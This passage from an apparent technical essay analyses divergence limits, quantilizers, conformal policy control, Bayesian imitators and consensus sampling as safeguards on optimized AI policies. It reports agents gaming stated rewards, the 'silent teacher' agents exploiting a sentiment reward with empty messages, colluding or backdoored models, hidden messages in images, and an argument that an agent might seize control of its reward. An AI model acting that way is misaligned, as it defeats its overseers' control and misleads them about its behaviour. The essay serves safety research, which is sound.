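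The gap between the KL optimum and the other policies narrows as budgets grow. At a budget of 13.8 nats (a factor of a million), the quantilizer gains 4.95 standard deviations and the KL optimum gains 5.26. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares best-of-n with the KL optimum as texts get longer, when each token depends on earlier ones and n grows exponentially with text length.

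### The same guarantee instead of the same budget

The same budget gives different protection under KL, Rényi and max-divergence limits. Suppose a harmful event has a base rate of one in a million, and the designer wants to guarantee that no policy within the limit makes it more likely than one in 100,000. For each limit, the next table gives the largest budget that guarantees this and the gain that budget still allows for a normal reward.

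| Limit | Largest budget (nats) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.000081 | 0.009 |
| KL | 0.000014 | 0.005 |

The ratio cap keeps its whole gain, allowing a win rate of 95%, while the KL limit allows about 50.2%, barely better than the base.

KL divergence is an average, so a rare event adds very little to it. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds only 0.000014 nats, so a KL limit can rule out a larger increase only if the whole budget is that small. But a useful improvement changes what the system does in most runs, and that adds whole nats. A ratio cap applies to each outcome separately, so the rare event and the useful improvement don't share one budget.

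The KL optimum's gain grows only slowly as the designer loosens the guarantee. If the designer accepts a probability of one in 1,000 for the same event, the KL optimum gains 0.11, while a quantilizer with a cap of 1,000 gains 3.37. At one in ten, the KL optimum gains 1.45 and the quantilizer 4.48. The KL optimum gains more than the quantilizer only if the designer accepts a probability above about 0.9, which is hardly any protection.

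The table assumes the worst policy in the KL budget, so it overstates KL's disadvantage if a developer deploys something close to the KL optimum, but the quantilizer can still allow more gain for the same risk. Suppose the harmful event consists of the highest-scoring millionth of the base's outcomes. An exponential tilt can gain at most 0.49 while keeping that event's probability below one in 100,000, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer. If harm is unrelated to reward, the tilt leaves its probability at one in a million for any budget, and the KL optimum is better, with a gain of 2.15. But a designer who knew that harm and reward were unrelated would have little need for a limit.

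A better argument for KL is that it allows much larger gains when successes are rare. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, and the base policy proves a given theorem in 1% of attempts. With a budget of 2.30 nats, a policy under the ratio cap can raise this to 10%, while a policy under the KL limit can reach 64%. If the base policy succeeds once in a million attempts, the cap allows one success in 100,000 and KL allows one in five. To draw out such rare abilities under a ratio cap, a designer has to set a very large factor, which also allows the probability of every harmful event to rise by up to that factor.

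If the base finds the proof in at least 10% of attempts, the choice of limit doesn't affect the achievable success rate, because every limit at 2.30 nats lets the policy succeed every time. At exactly 10%, all the limits have the same best policy, which is the base restricted to correct proofs. A KL limit is then as safe as a cap if training finds that policy, but the designer would still have to check that it did.

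### What pure guarantees cost in privacy

In privacy research, a worst-case guarantee requires extra data. In Bun and Steinke's example of publishing the share of people who have each of d attributes (one-way marginals), the number of records needed grows with d under pure differential privacy but only with √d under their zero-concentrated definition.

The difference arises when the total privacy limit is divided among the d shares. In a dataset of n records, one person's record changes each share by at most 1/n. To keep the total within ε, the publisher can allow a privacy loss of only ε/d per share, so the Laplace noise on each must be proportional to d/(εn). Under the zero-concentrated definition, each share is allowed ρ/d, but the privacy loss falls with the square of the noise, so the Gaussian noise need only be proportional to √(d/ρ)/n.

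For example, suppose an agency publishes 10,000 proportions, each with noise that has a standard deviation of one percentage point. It needs about 1.4 million records with ε = 1, but only 10,000 with ρ = 0.5, the value that ε = 1 implies.

Bun and Steinke prove that a publisher can convert any zero-concentrated method for answering queries of this kind into a pure one with ten times the error by increasing the number of records from n to 5n². For one-way marginals, no conversion can reduce this quadratic increase by more than a constant factor.

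Agents that take many steps face a similar cost if the designer divides a ratio cap among the steps. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, each with a normally distributed reward, and the total budget is 2.30 nats. Measured in standard deviations of the total reward, the gains are:

| Limit | Gain, 100 steps | Gain, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| KL, divided equally among steps | 2.15 | 2.15 |
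| Ratio cap on the whole run | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Ratio cap, divided equally among steps | 0.55 | 0.09 |

In this example, a designer can divide a KL budget among the steps without losing any of the gain. Dividing a ratio cap loses most of it, because each step may then drop only a tiny fraction of the base's behaviour, however much better the remaining options are. To keep the gain of 1.75, the designer has to rank whole runs and choose among the best tenth, which is harder when the agent acts in the real world and can't try a task ten times.

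### Setting the cap from data

The figures so far assume that the designer knows how large a cap is acceptable. Conformal Policy Control (Prinster et al.), which clips an optimized policy against a safe one, uses past data from the safe policy to choose the cap. The user sets a risk tolerance r, such as "at most 20% of actions may violate the constraint", and the method looks for the loosest cap that meets it.

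It works as follows:

1. The safe policy acts for a while, and the developer records whether each action violated the constraint. Some of the records serve to train the optimized policy, and the rest form a calibration set.
2. For a low threshold T, the developer computes the clipped policy and weights each calibration case by the ratio of its probabilities under the clipped and safe policies.
3. The weighted average of the violations estimates the clipped policy's risk. The estimate also includes one imaginary case, the next action, which it counts as the worst possible outcome with the largest possible weight.
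4. The developer raises T step by step and stops when the estimate first exceeds r. The last threshold that passed becomes the cap.
5. The system then samples from the clipped policy by rejection sampling.

The method tests thresholds in order, starting from the safest, and stops at the first one that fails. If a developer instead tested many thresholds and kept the most aggressive one that looked safe, the choice would favour thresholds whose risk was underestimated by chance.

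The guarantee holds for a finite number of records and needs no model of the reward or the harm. Let losses lie between 0 and B. The expected loss of the next action is then at most

r + max(r, B − r) · s,

where s measures how much the chosen threshold changes, in relative terms, if one calibration case is swapped for another. With r = 0.2, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The theorem assumes that the safe policy itself meets the tolerance, and it applies to exact weights. Those are too expensive to compute over several rounds of improvement, so in practice Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

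Because of the imaginary case, certifying a larger cap takes more recorded cases. If the deployed policy can make an action ten times as likely, the next action may have a weight of 10, while the recorded weights average about 1. The estimated risk is then about 10/(n + 10), even if none of the n recorded cases shows a violation. A tolerance of 1% therefore requires about 1,000 cases without a violation, and a tolerance of one in 100,000 requires about a million.

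Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments, two of which test the ratio cap.

The first experiment tests only the underlying statistical method, without a policy to clip. A language model had answered medical questions, and a filter removed claims whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which a stricter filter can raise or lower. Over 25 random splits of the data and 20 tolerances between 0.5% and 10%, the method kept this share at or below the tolerance. It also retained at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, and often many more.

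In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to label from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It started with 48 records from a region of typical cases, then chose 10 more one at a time, preferring those it was most uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues made unusual records likely to break an artificial constraint, so a learner that preferred uncertain records would tend to break it. The clipped policy kept violations at the 20% target while its prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unclipped learner.

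The third experiment simulates the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, and a synthetic test function scored them and marked some as infeasible, like proteins that a cell can't produce. The model trained on its own results over 20 rounds and improved. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. A cap kept the share of infeasible proposals under control, and at tolerances above 0.6 the capped model optimized slightly better than the uncapped one, probably because the uncapped model used most of its tests on infeasible sequences.

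The same pattern appeared in another experiment, on a two-dimensional optimization problem. With a tolerance of 40%, the clipped method stayed below the target at all three settings tested, while a standard method exceeded it at all three without achieving a higher reward.

These results suggest that safety limits don't always reduce performance. But they come from settings where a violation wastes a test, and a designer can tolerate many wasted tests. A tolerance above 60% would be absurd for a system that could delete backups. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare harm, since none used a tolerance near one in a million.

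The guarantee covers the average over all situations, so the risk in one situation can be much higher. It also depends on the mix of situations staying the same. If users start asking different questions, the developer has to recalibrate.

### Quantilizers in games and simulated robots

Everitt and colleagues studied quantilizers in multi-step decision problems in 2017. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested them on more complex problems, using three tasks in which the stated reward differed from the true one.

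| Task | Stated reward | True reward | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Position to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | Forward lean | Distance and time upright | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers | 380 |

The quantilizers learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest stated reward, from the top half to the top 1% depending on the quantilizer. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the stated reward.

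The reinforcement learners scored well on the stated reward and badly on the true one. The car stayed on the right-hand slope without reaching the goal, the robot leaned forward until it fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners on all three tasks, but only the top-1% quantilizer on Hopper did substantially better than plain imitation. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

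This was the opposite of what the theory suggested, since Video Pinball was the only task where the quantilizer had a guarantee. Carey points out that the theorem applies to exact quantilizers, whereas the experiments used neural networks trained on a sample of demonstrations. The sample was sometimes tiny, as the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four. A network trained on so few examples can do things no demonstrator did, and the training did not enforce a ratio cap. The experiments therefore compare ways of choosing training data more than they test the cap.

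Carey also proved when quantilization gives the best guarantee and when it does not. The hidden reward is the difference between the true and stated rewards, and the proof assumes that its average under the demonstrations is not too low. If the hidden reward has an upper limit, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximizing the stated reward, not from a quantilizer in between. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

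### Later tests on language models and robots

Tests on language models have mostly used best-of-n and softer versions of it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. An established reward model stood in for the true reward, and weaker proxy models were trained on its preferences. As the number of answers drawn grew, the true reward of the answer with the highest proxy score rose and then fell. The same happened with a variant that draws a random number of answers.

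Soft best-of-n picks at random among the n draws, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score, instead of always taking the top answer. So, much as with a quantilizer, no single overrated answer decides the outcome. With a well-chosen strength, soft best-of-n reached the peak of the true reward without the later decline. But choosing the strength well requires some measure of the true reward.

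*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports similar results for models that control robots from images and instructions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic scores. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Soft selection among 75 candidates raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points at the better settings, but very soft selection lost most of the improvement.

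Another remedy corrects the scores and leaves the distribution unchanged. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer the reward model is uncertain about, then picks the answer with the best corrected score. If the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, it removes the advantage of exploits but little of the advantage of good answers. A developer can combine both remedies, because any rule that picks one of n draws keeps the ratio cap of n. The cap limits the damage if the uncertainty estimate is wrong.

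## Whether the base distribution can be trusted

A divergence limit bounds the policy's risk relative to the base's risk, so its guarantee depends on how safe the base is. If a base model writes insecure code in 5% of its answers, a max-divergence limit of ln 10 lets the policy do so in up to 50%. Even a limit of zero, which forces the policy to copy the base, leaves the rate at 5%.

Designers usually trust the base distribution Q because it was trained to imitate people they trust, such as careful programmers. Q approximates those people's distribution over actions, H, so limiting the policy's divergence from Q keeps the policy close to H only if Q is itself close to H in a suitable sense.

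### Adding the imitation error

For any outcome, the log-ratio of the policy P to the people H splits into two parts:

ln(P/H) = ln(P/Q) + ln(Q/H).

The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so

D_∞(P||H) ≤ D_∞(P||Q) + D_∞(Q||H).

Max-divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, so a designer can add budgets, which multiplies the likelihood ratios. If no outcome is more than twice as likely under the base distribution as under the human one, and none is more than ten times as likely under the policy as under the base, then none is more than twenty times as likely under the policy as under the human distribution.

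KL divergence has no such rule. Averaging the log-ratios over P gives

KL(P||H) = KL(P||Q) + E_P[ln(Q/H)].

The last term averages the imitation error over what the policy does, while KL(Q||H) averages it over what the base does. An optimized policy may favor the actions where the error is largest. Suppose the people wipe a disk by mistake once in 10¹² tasks and the base does so once in a million. KL(Q||H) is then about 0.000013 nats. The worst policy within a KL limit of ln 10 from the base wipes the disk in 20% of tasks. Its divergence from the people is 5.1 nats, more than twice the sum of its divergence from the base and the base's divergence from the people.

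Rényi divergences obey a weaker rule. Mironov proves a triangle inequality that needs higher orders on the right than on the left. For order 2, one version is

D_2(P||H) ≤ 1.5 · D_4(P||Q) + D_3(Q||H).

The factor in front of the first term grows without limit as the order on the left falls to 1. Another inequality, D_α(P||H) ≤ D_α(P||Q) + D_∞(Q||H), holds at every order, including for KL. If the ratio Q/H is bounded, a limit on the KL divergence from the base distribution Q therefore also limits the KL divergence from the human distribution H.

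### The wrong direction

These inequalities all require a limit on D(Q||H), the divergence of the base from the people. Imitation learning limits D(H||Q) instead. Training raises the average log probability that the model gives to the people's recorded actions, which is equivalent to lowering KL(H||Q), or E_H[ln(H/Q)]. Researchers often judge the result by the same quantity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, measures imitation by the KL divergence of the expert's whole course of action from the learned policy's. To train on KL(Q||H), a developer would need to know how likely the people are to take each action the model proposes, and people can't supply these probabilities.

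Cohen and colleagues show the consequence with a coin. Suppose the trusted coin H always lands tails, its imitation Q lands heads with probability 0.01, and the policy P copies Q exactly. KL(P||Q) is zero and KL(H||Q) is about 0.01 nats, but KL(P||H) is infinite because P sometimes lands heads and H never does. Max-divergence doesn't help, because H is Q restricted to tails, so the Rényi divergence of H from Q is about 0.01 nats at every order.

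A limit on D(H||Q) still gives some protection. If the people never cause an event E, and D(H||Q) is at most c nats at any order from 1 upwards, then Q(E) is at most 1 − e^(−c). An error of 0.01 nats therefore allows the base to cause E in up to about 1% of runs, and a policy with a max-divergence limit of ln 10 from the base could then cause it in up to about 10%. But errors add up over long answers. At 0.01 nats per token, the error over a 500-token answer is 5 nats, and the upper limit on Q(E) rises to 99.3%.

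More demonstrations don't always reduce the error. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes a setting in which no number of demonstrations is enough to match a particular demonstrator's distribution, whether the mismatch is measured by total variation or by KL in either direction. A learner in that setting can still earn the maximum reward without any demonstrations.

### A Bayesian imitator in an unprecedented situation

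Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator has the same weakness. A Bayesian imitator keeps many candidate models of the people it imitates, weights each one by how well it has predicted their actions, and predicts with the weighted average. In the theorem, the candidates are all possible prediction programs, and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs start with more weight. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

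Let E be an event that has never happened before, and suppose it happens now. Choose any target below the highest expected reward that the imitator's own predictions of the world allow. The theorem states that some policy exceeds the target and has a small KL divergence from the imitator over all its later actions. The divergence is at most Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event and the target, plus a constant for the search code. (The paper prints the limit as Δ/ln 2, which is about twice as large, but its proof supports the smaller figure.)

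The proof has four steps:

1. Take any candidate program s. Write a new program s′ that behaves like s until E happens, and then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows it. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.
2. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions. No record of the people's behaviour can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
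3. Adding up over every s, the programs that switch hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. After E, they all predict the same reward-seeking policy.
4. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the reward-seeking policy. The log-ratio is at most Δ · ln 2 on every sequence, and so is its average.

The proof doesn't depend on how the people behave. They might never do anything like what the reward-seeking policy does, but the imitator still assigns some probability to their doing so after E. More data help only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they occur, and this happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The first day of the year 3000, for example, is an unprecedented event with a very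 short description. An agent can copy the imitator until such an event, which adds no KL divergence, and then use its whole KL budget.

The imitator can learn because it gives every candidate some weight, including the one that describes the people correctly, but this also causes the weakness. If that candidate starts with weight w, no outcome is ever more than 1/w times as likely under the people as under the imitator. This caps the ratio in the wrong direction, because it doesn't limit how much more likely an outcome can be under the imitator than under the people.

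How much the theorem matters in practice depends on Δ, which nobody has calculated for a real system. If Δ were 300 bits, the reward-seeking policy would need 208 nats. That is far more than a developer would allow for one answer, but an agent that departs from its base by only 0.001 nats per token would reach that total after 208,000 tokens. The theorem is also about reward, so it implies danger only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often is, since an agent in the real world might secure its reward permanently by taking control of it from people. Real imitators are neural networks, and the paper cites an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate the same preference for short programs.

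### The same failure under a ratio cap

Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for KL, but it extends to the stricter limits. Step 4 holds for each sequence separately (the paper's appendix contains this inequality), so the max-divergence of the reward-seeking policy from the imitator is also at most Δ · ln 2 nats, as is its Rényi divergence of every order. A max-divergence limit of that size lets the system follow the reward-seeking policy in every run, just as a KL budget does.

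Below that size, the limits still differ. Suppose Δ is 30 bits, or 20.8 nats, and the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy the minimum weight of 2^(−30). With a budget of ln 10, a KL limit lets the system switch to that policy in about 13% of runs, while a ratio cap lets it switch in about one run in 100 million. A small ratio cap remains useful, but it still lets the system use the policy at a multiple of its base rate, which should have been zero.

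### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens in practice by training the language-model agents mentioned earlier, which had KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the open model Mixtral-8x7B played the student. The teacher's reward was a small classifier's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply sounded. An episode ended at 256 tokens. The base policy was also Mixtral, so the agent was a modified copy of the model it was supposed to stay near.

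The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student usually sent an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral itself gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of its budget on the same change and succeeded only some of the time.

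Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the more heavily optimized teacher won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the average KL per token, but it didn't make the teachers behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

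They also infer that the agents were further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A policy that is silent in every episode fits within 10 nats only if the base is silent in at least one episode in 22,000, and they find it implausible that so many real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. That is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which may well contain broken transcripts with empty turns. The experiment also doesn't test one step of the theorem, because silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal for this reward. But it does show that a modest KL budget can allow a lasting change of behaviour if the base model tends to continue whatever pattern it sees.

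The experiment is now dated. It consisted of seven small training runs on a model released in 2023, and Cohen and colleagues still described current systems in the 2025 version as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Models have become much stronger since then, and training practice has changed, not always towards tighter limits. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* presents a run with a KL penalty of zero as healthy, and in such a run the base gives no protection, however trustworthy it is.

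One commenter on a forum post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued that if an agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, an imitator can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that reward can be extrapolated further than behaviour, since people would reward a cure for malaria even if it took steps they would never have taken. A third compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier with changes too small to notice, and suggested penalizing divergence in a summary of the text as well as in its tokens. By the data processing inequality, a summary's divergence is never larger than the full text's, so this would help only if the summary had a tighter limit than the text.

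### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base distribution and keeping the KL limit. They take this remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that takes an action only if, under every plausible model of the people it imitates, they might take that action.

The imitator ranks its candidate models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives. The lowest values usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks a person to choose. Here is an example with two candidates, after an error that a server has never shown before:

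| Next action | Candidate A | Candidate B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wipe the disk | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask a person | | | 0.2 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the two candidates equal weight would wipe the disk in 10% of cases.

If α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of the correct candidate, that candidate stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. So Q ≤ H for every sequence of actions, and the log-ratio of any policy to the people is at most its log-ratio to the imitator. The 2024 paper concludes that a KL budget measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people. Because the inequality holds for each outcome, the same is true of a ratio cap and of a Rényi limit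 of any order above 1. Under any of these limits, an act the people never commit has zero probability.

In return, the system sometimes has to stop and ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the probability falls to zero, though the number of questions over T steps can still grow in proportion to T^(2/3). In their toy example, an imitator recommends restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't follow the preferences the human agent would have used. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which brought a request, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or in 4% of requests. No client left in any of 20 runs.

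Nobody has built such an imitator at the scale of a language model, because the calculation is intractable. Several separately trained models could be used in place of the list of candidates, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. The guarantee also requires the candidates to include the correct description of the people.

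### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling, by Kalai and colleagues, is the main practical reply to the problem of an untrustworthy base. It combines m models, at least s of which the designer believes to be safe, without knowing which ones. It needs only to draw answers from each model and compute their probabilities:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all m models. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all m.
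3. If the test rejects y, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and half the time the third writes the same program, which has a hidden flaw. Each safe model would write that program once in a billion answers. A round has a 1/6 chance of drawing the program and, if it is drawn, a six in a billion chance of accepting it, so the chance of releasing it is one in a billion per round.

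The proof follows the same arithmetic. A round proposes y with the average of all m probabilities and accepts it with the ratio in step 2, so it releases y with probability g(y), the average of the s smallest values. Over R rounds, the probability is at most R · g(y). The average of the s smallest values is no larger than the average over any chosen group of s models. Summing over any set of harmful answers U, including sets that nobody has thought of, therefore gives

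P(U) ≤ R · (average probability of U under any s models).

This bound holds in particular for the s models that are safest with respect to U. It is a ratio cap of ln R with the average of those models as the base, and the designer doesn't need to know which models they are. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so harm or leaked information can build up over many prompts.

Consensus sampling is also optimal, in that no method can abstain less often without a higher worst-case ratio. Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all answers, which is the chance that a single round succeeds. Kalai and colleagues prove that the distribution g/Z has a worst-case ratio of 1/Z to the average of any s models, and that every other distribution that always answers has a higher one. Any other distribution must give some answer y more probability than g(y)/Z, so its ratio to the average of the s models that give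 y the lowest probability exceeds 1/Z. Abstaining part of the time lowers the ratio in proportion. With Z = 0.1 and R = 10, consensus sampling abstains 35% of the time, and its true worst-case ratio is 6.5, lower than the guaranteed 10.

A designer can also use g to limit an optimized policy M. The system draws an answer y from M, accepts it with probability min(1, T · g(y)/M(y)), and otherwise abstains. It then releases y with probability at most T · g(y), so its risk is at most T times the average risk of the safest s models. This is the rejection sampling from earlier sections, with a pool of models replacing the single base, and it doesn't require computing Z.

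### How much the models must overlap

Consensus sampling abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, so it is useful only if Z is not too small. If most of the models are safe, Z is at least their overlap divided by s, where the overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability any safe model gives that answer. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, or about 0.5% after 50 rounds.

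Models often overlap enough on short answers but usually not on long texts, where small differences in style accumulate. If one model approves a request 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, their overlap is 0.9. But suppose two safe models differ only in their punctuation, and at each of 500 independent places one uses a dash 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is about six in a million. If the third model shares nothing with them, the sampler needs about 220,000 rounds to answer half the time, and the guarantee then allows the risk to rise by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues point out that good language models are less extreme than this, since a model tends to keep using dashes if they appear in the first half of a text.

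One test of consensus sampling used images that hide a message. An image model, Janus-Pro-7B, generated pictures for 30 prompts, and one of the three sources secretly encoded a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its pictures. Inspecting a picture cannot reveal the number, but the safe sources give such a picture a far lower probability than the unsafe source does. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number in a third of cases. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete and each round had an even chance of success. With only 30 prompts, the result is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

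Several ideas for increasing overlap remain untested. Large models could write short hints for a small trusted model that produces the final answer, or check its answers at the end. Developers could also train the large models to stay close to the small one. A cruder option is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, which saves many rounds but weakens the guarantee by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues defend this by analogy with differential privacy, where large privacy budgets often protect better in practice than the theory guarantees.

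### Removing the abstentions

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the last step so that the system always answers. After R rejections, it keeps the candidates that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them, and releases the one with the largest total probability under the m − s models that rate it most likely. The paper proves that the risk is at most

R · (average risk of the safest s models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

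where ρ is the chance that this last step releases something harmful. It treats the second term as negligible because Z is positive and R can grow. But in the punctuation example, (1 − Z)^R is still 0.9998 after 65 rounds, so the bound is hardly better than ρ, and the paper gives no limit on ρ.

The paper's simulations, with 8,000 runs per setting, took probabilities from small language models and altered them to create the unsafe ones. The paper counts an abstention as a failure, so the new method has a far higher "safe rate" than consensus sampling. The next table separates the outcomes, and its last column is the remainder after the two figures the paper reports.

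| Setting and method | Abstains | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority, consensus sampling | 71.8% | 20.4% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority, new method | 0% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Colluding unsafe models, consensus sampling | 83.0% | 1.5% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe models, new method | 0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The new method released an unsafe model's answer on about twice as many requests as consensus sampling did. But a smaller share of its answers came from unsafe models, because consensus sampling rarely answered, and when the unsafe models colluded, most of the few answers it gave came from them. An answer from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful, and consensus sampling is likely to accept one only if other models also assign it a high probability. Which method is better depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a harmful answer.

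### Errors that the models share

Neither version helps with a fault that all the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than m − s of the models, while some prompts defeat the safeguards of many models at once. The Bayesian theorem suggests another shared fault. Suppose every model in the pool is an open-minded imitator that gives a simple reward-seeking policy at least 2^(−30) of its weight. Then the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to any output is at least 2^(−30) times the probability that policy assigns to it, and consensus sampling can produce the output with up to R times that average probability.

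Choosing s = 1 gives the strictest version, in which each round releases an answer with probability equal to the lowest that any model assigns it. The imitator that asks for help applies the same rule to its candidates. A single model can prevent an act by assigning it zero probability, but a single malicious model can also make the system abstain every time.
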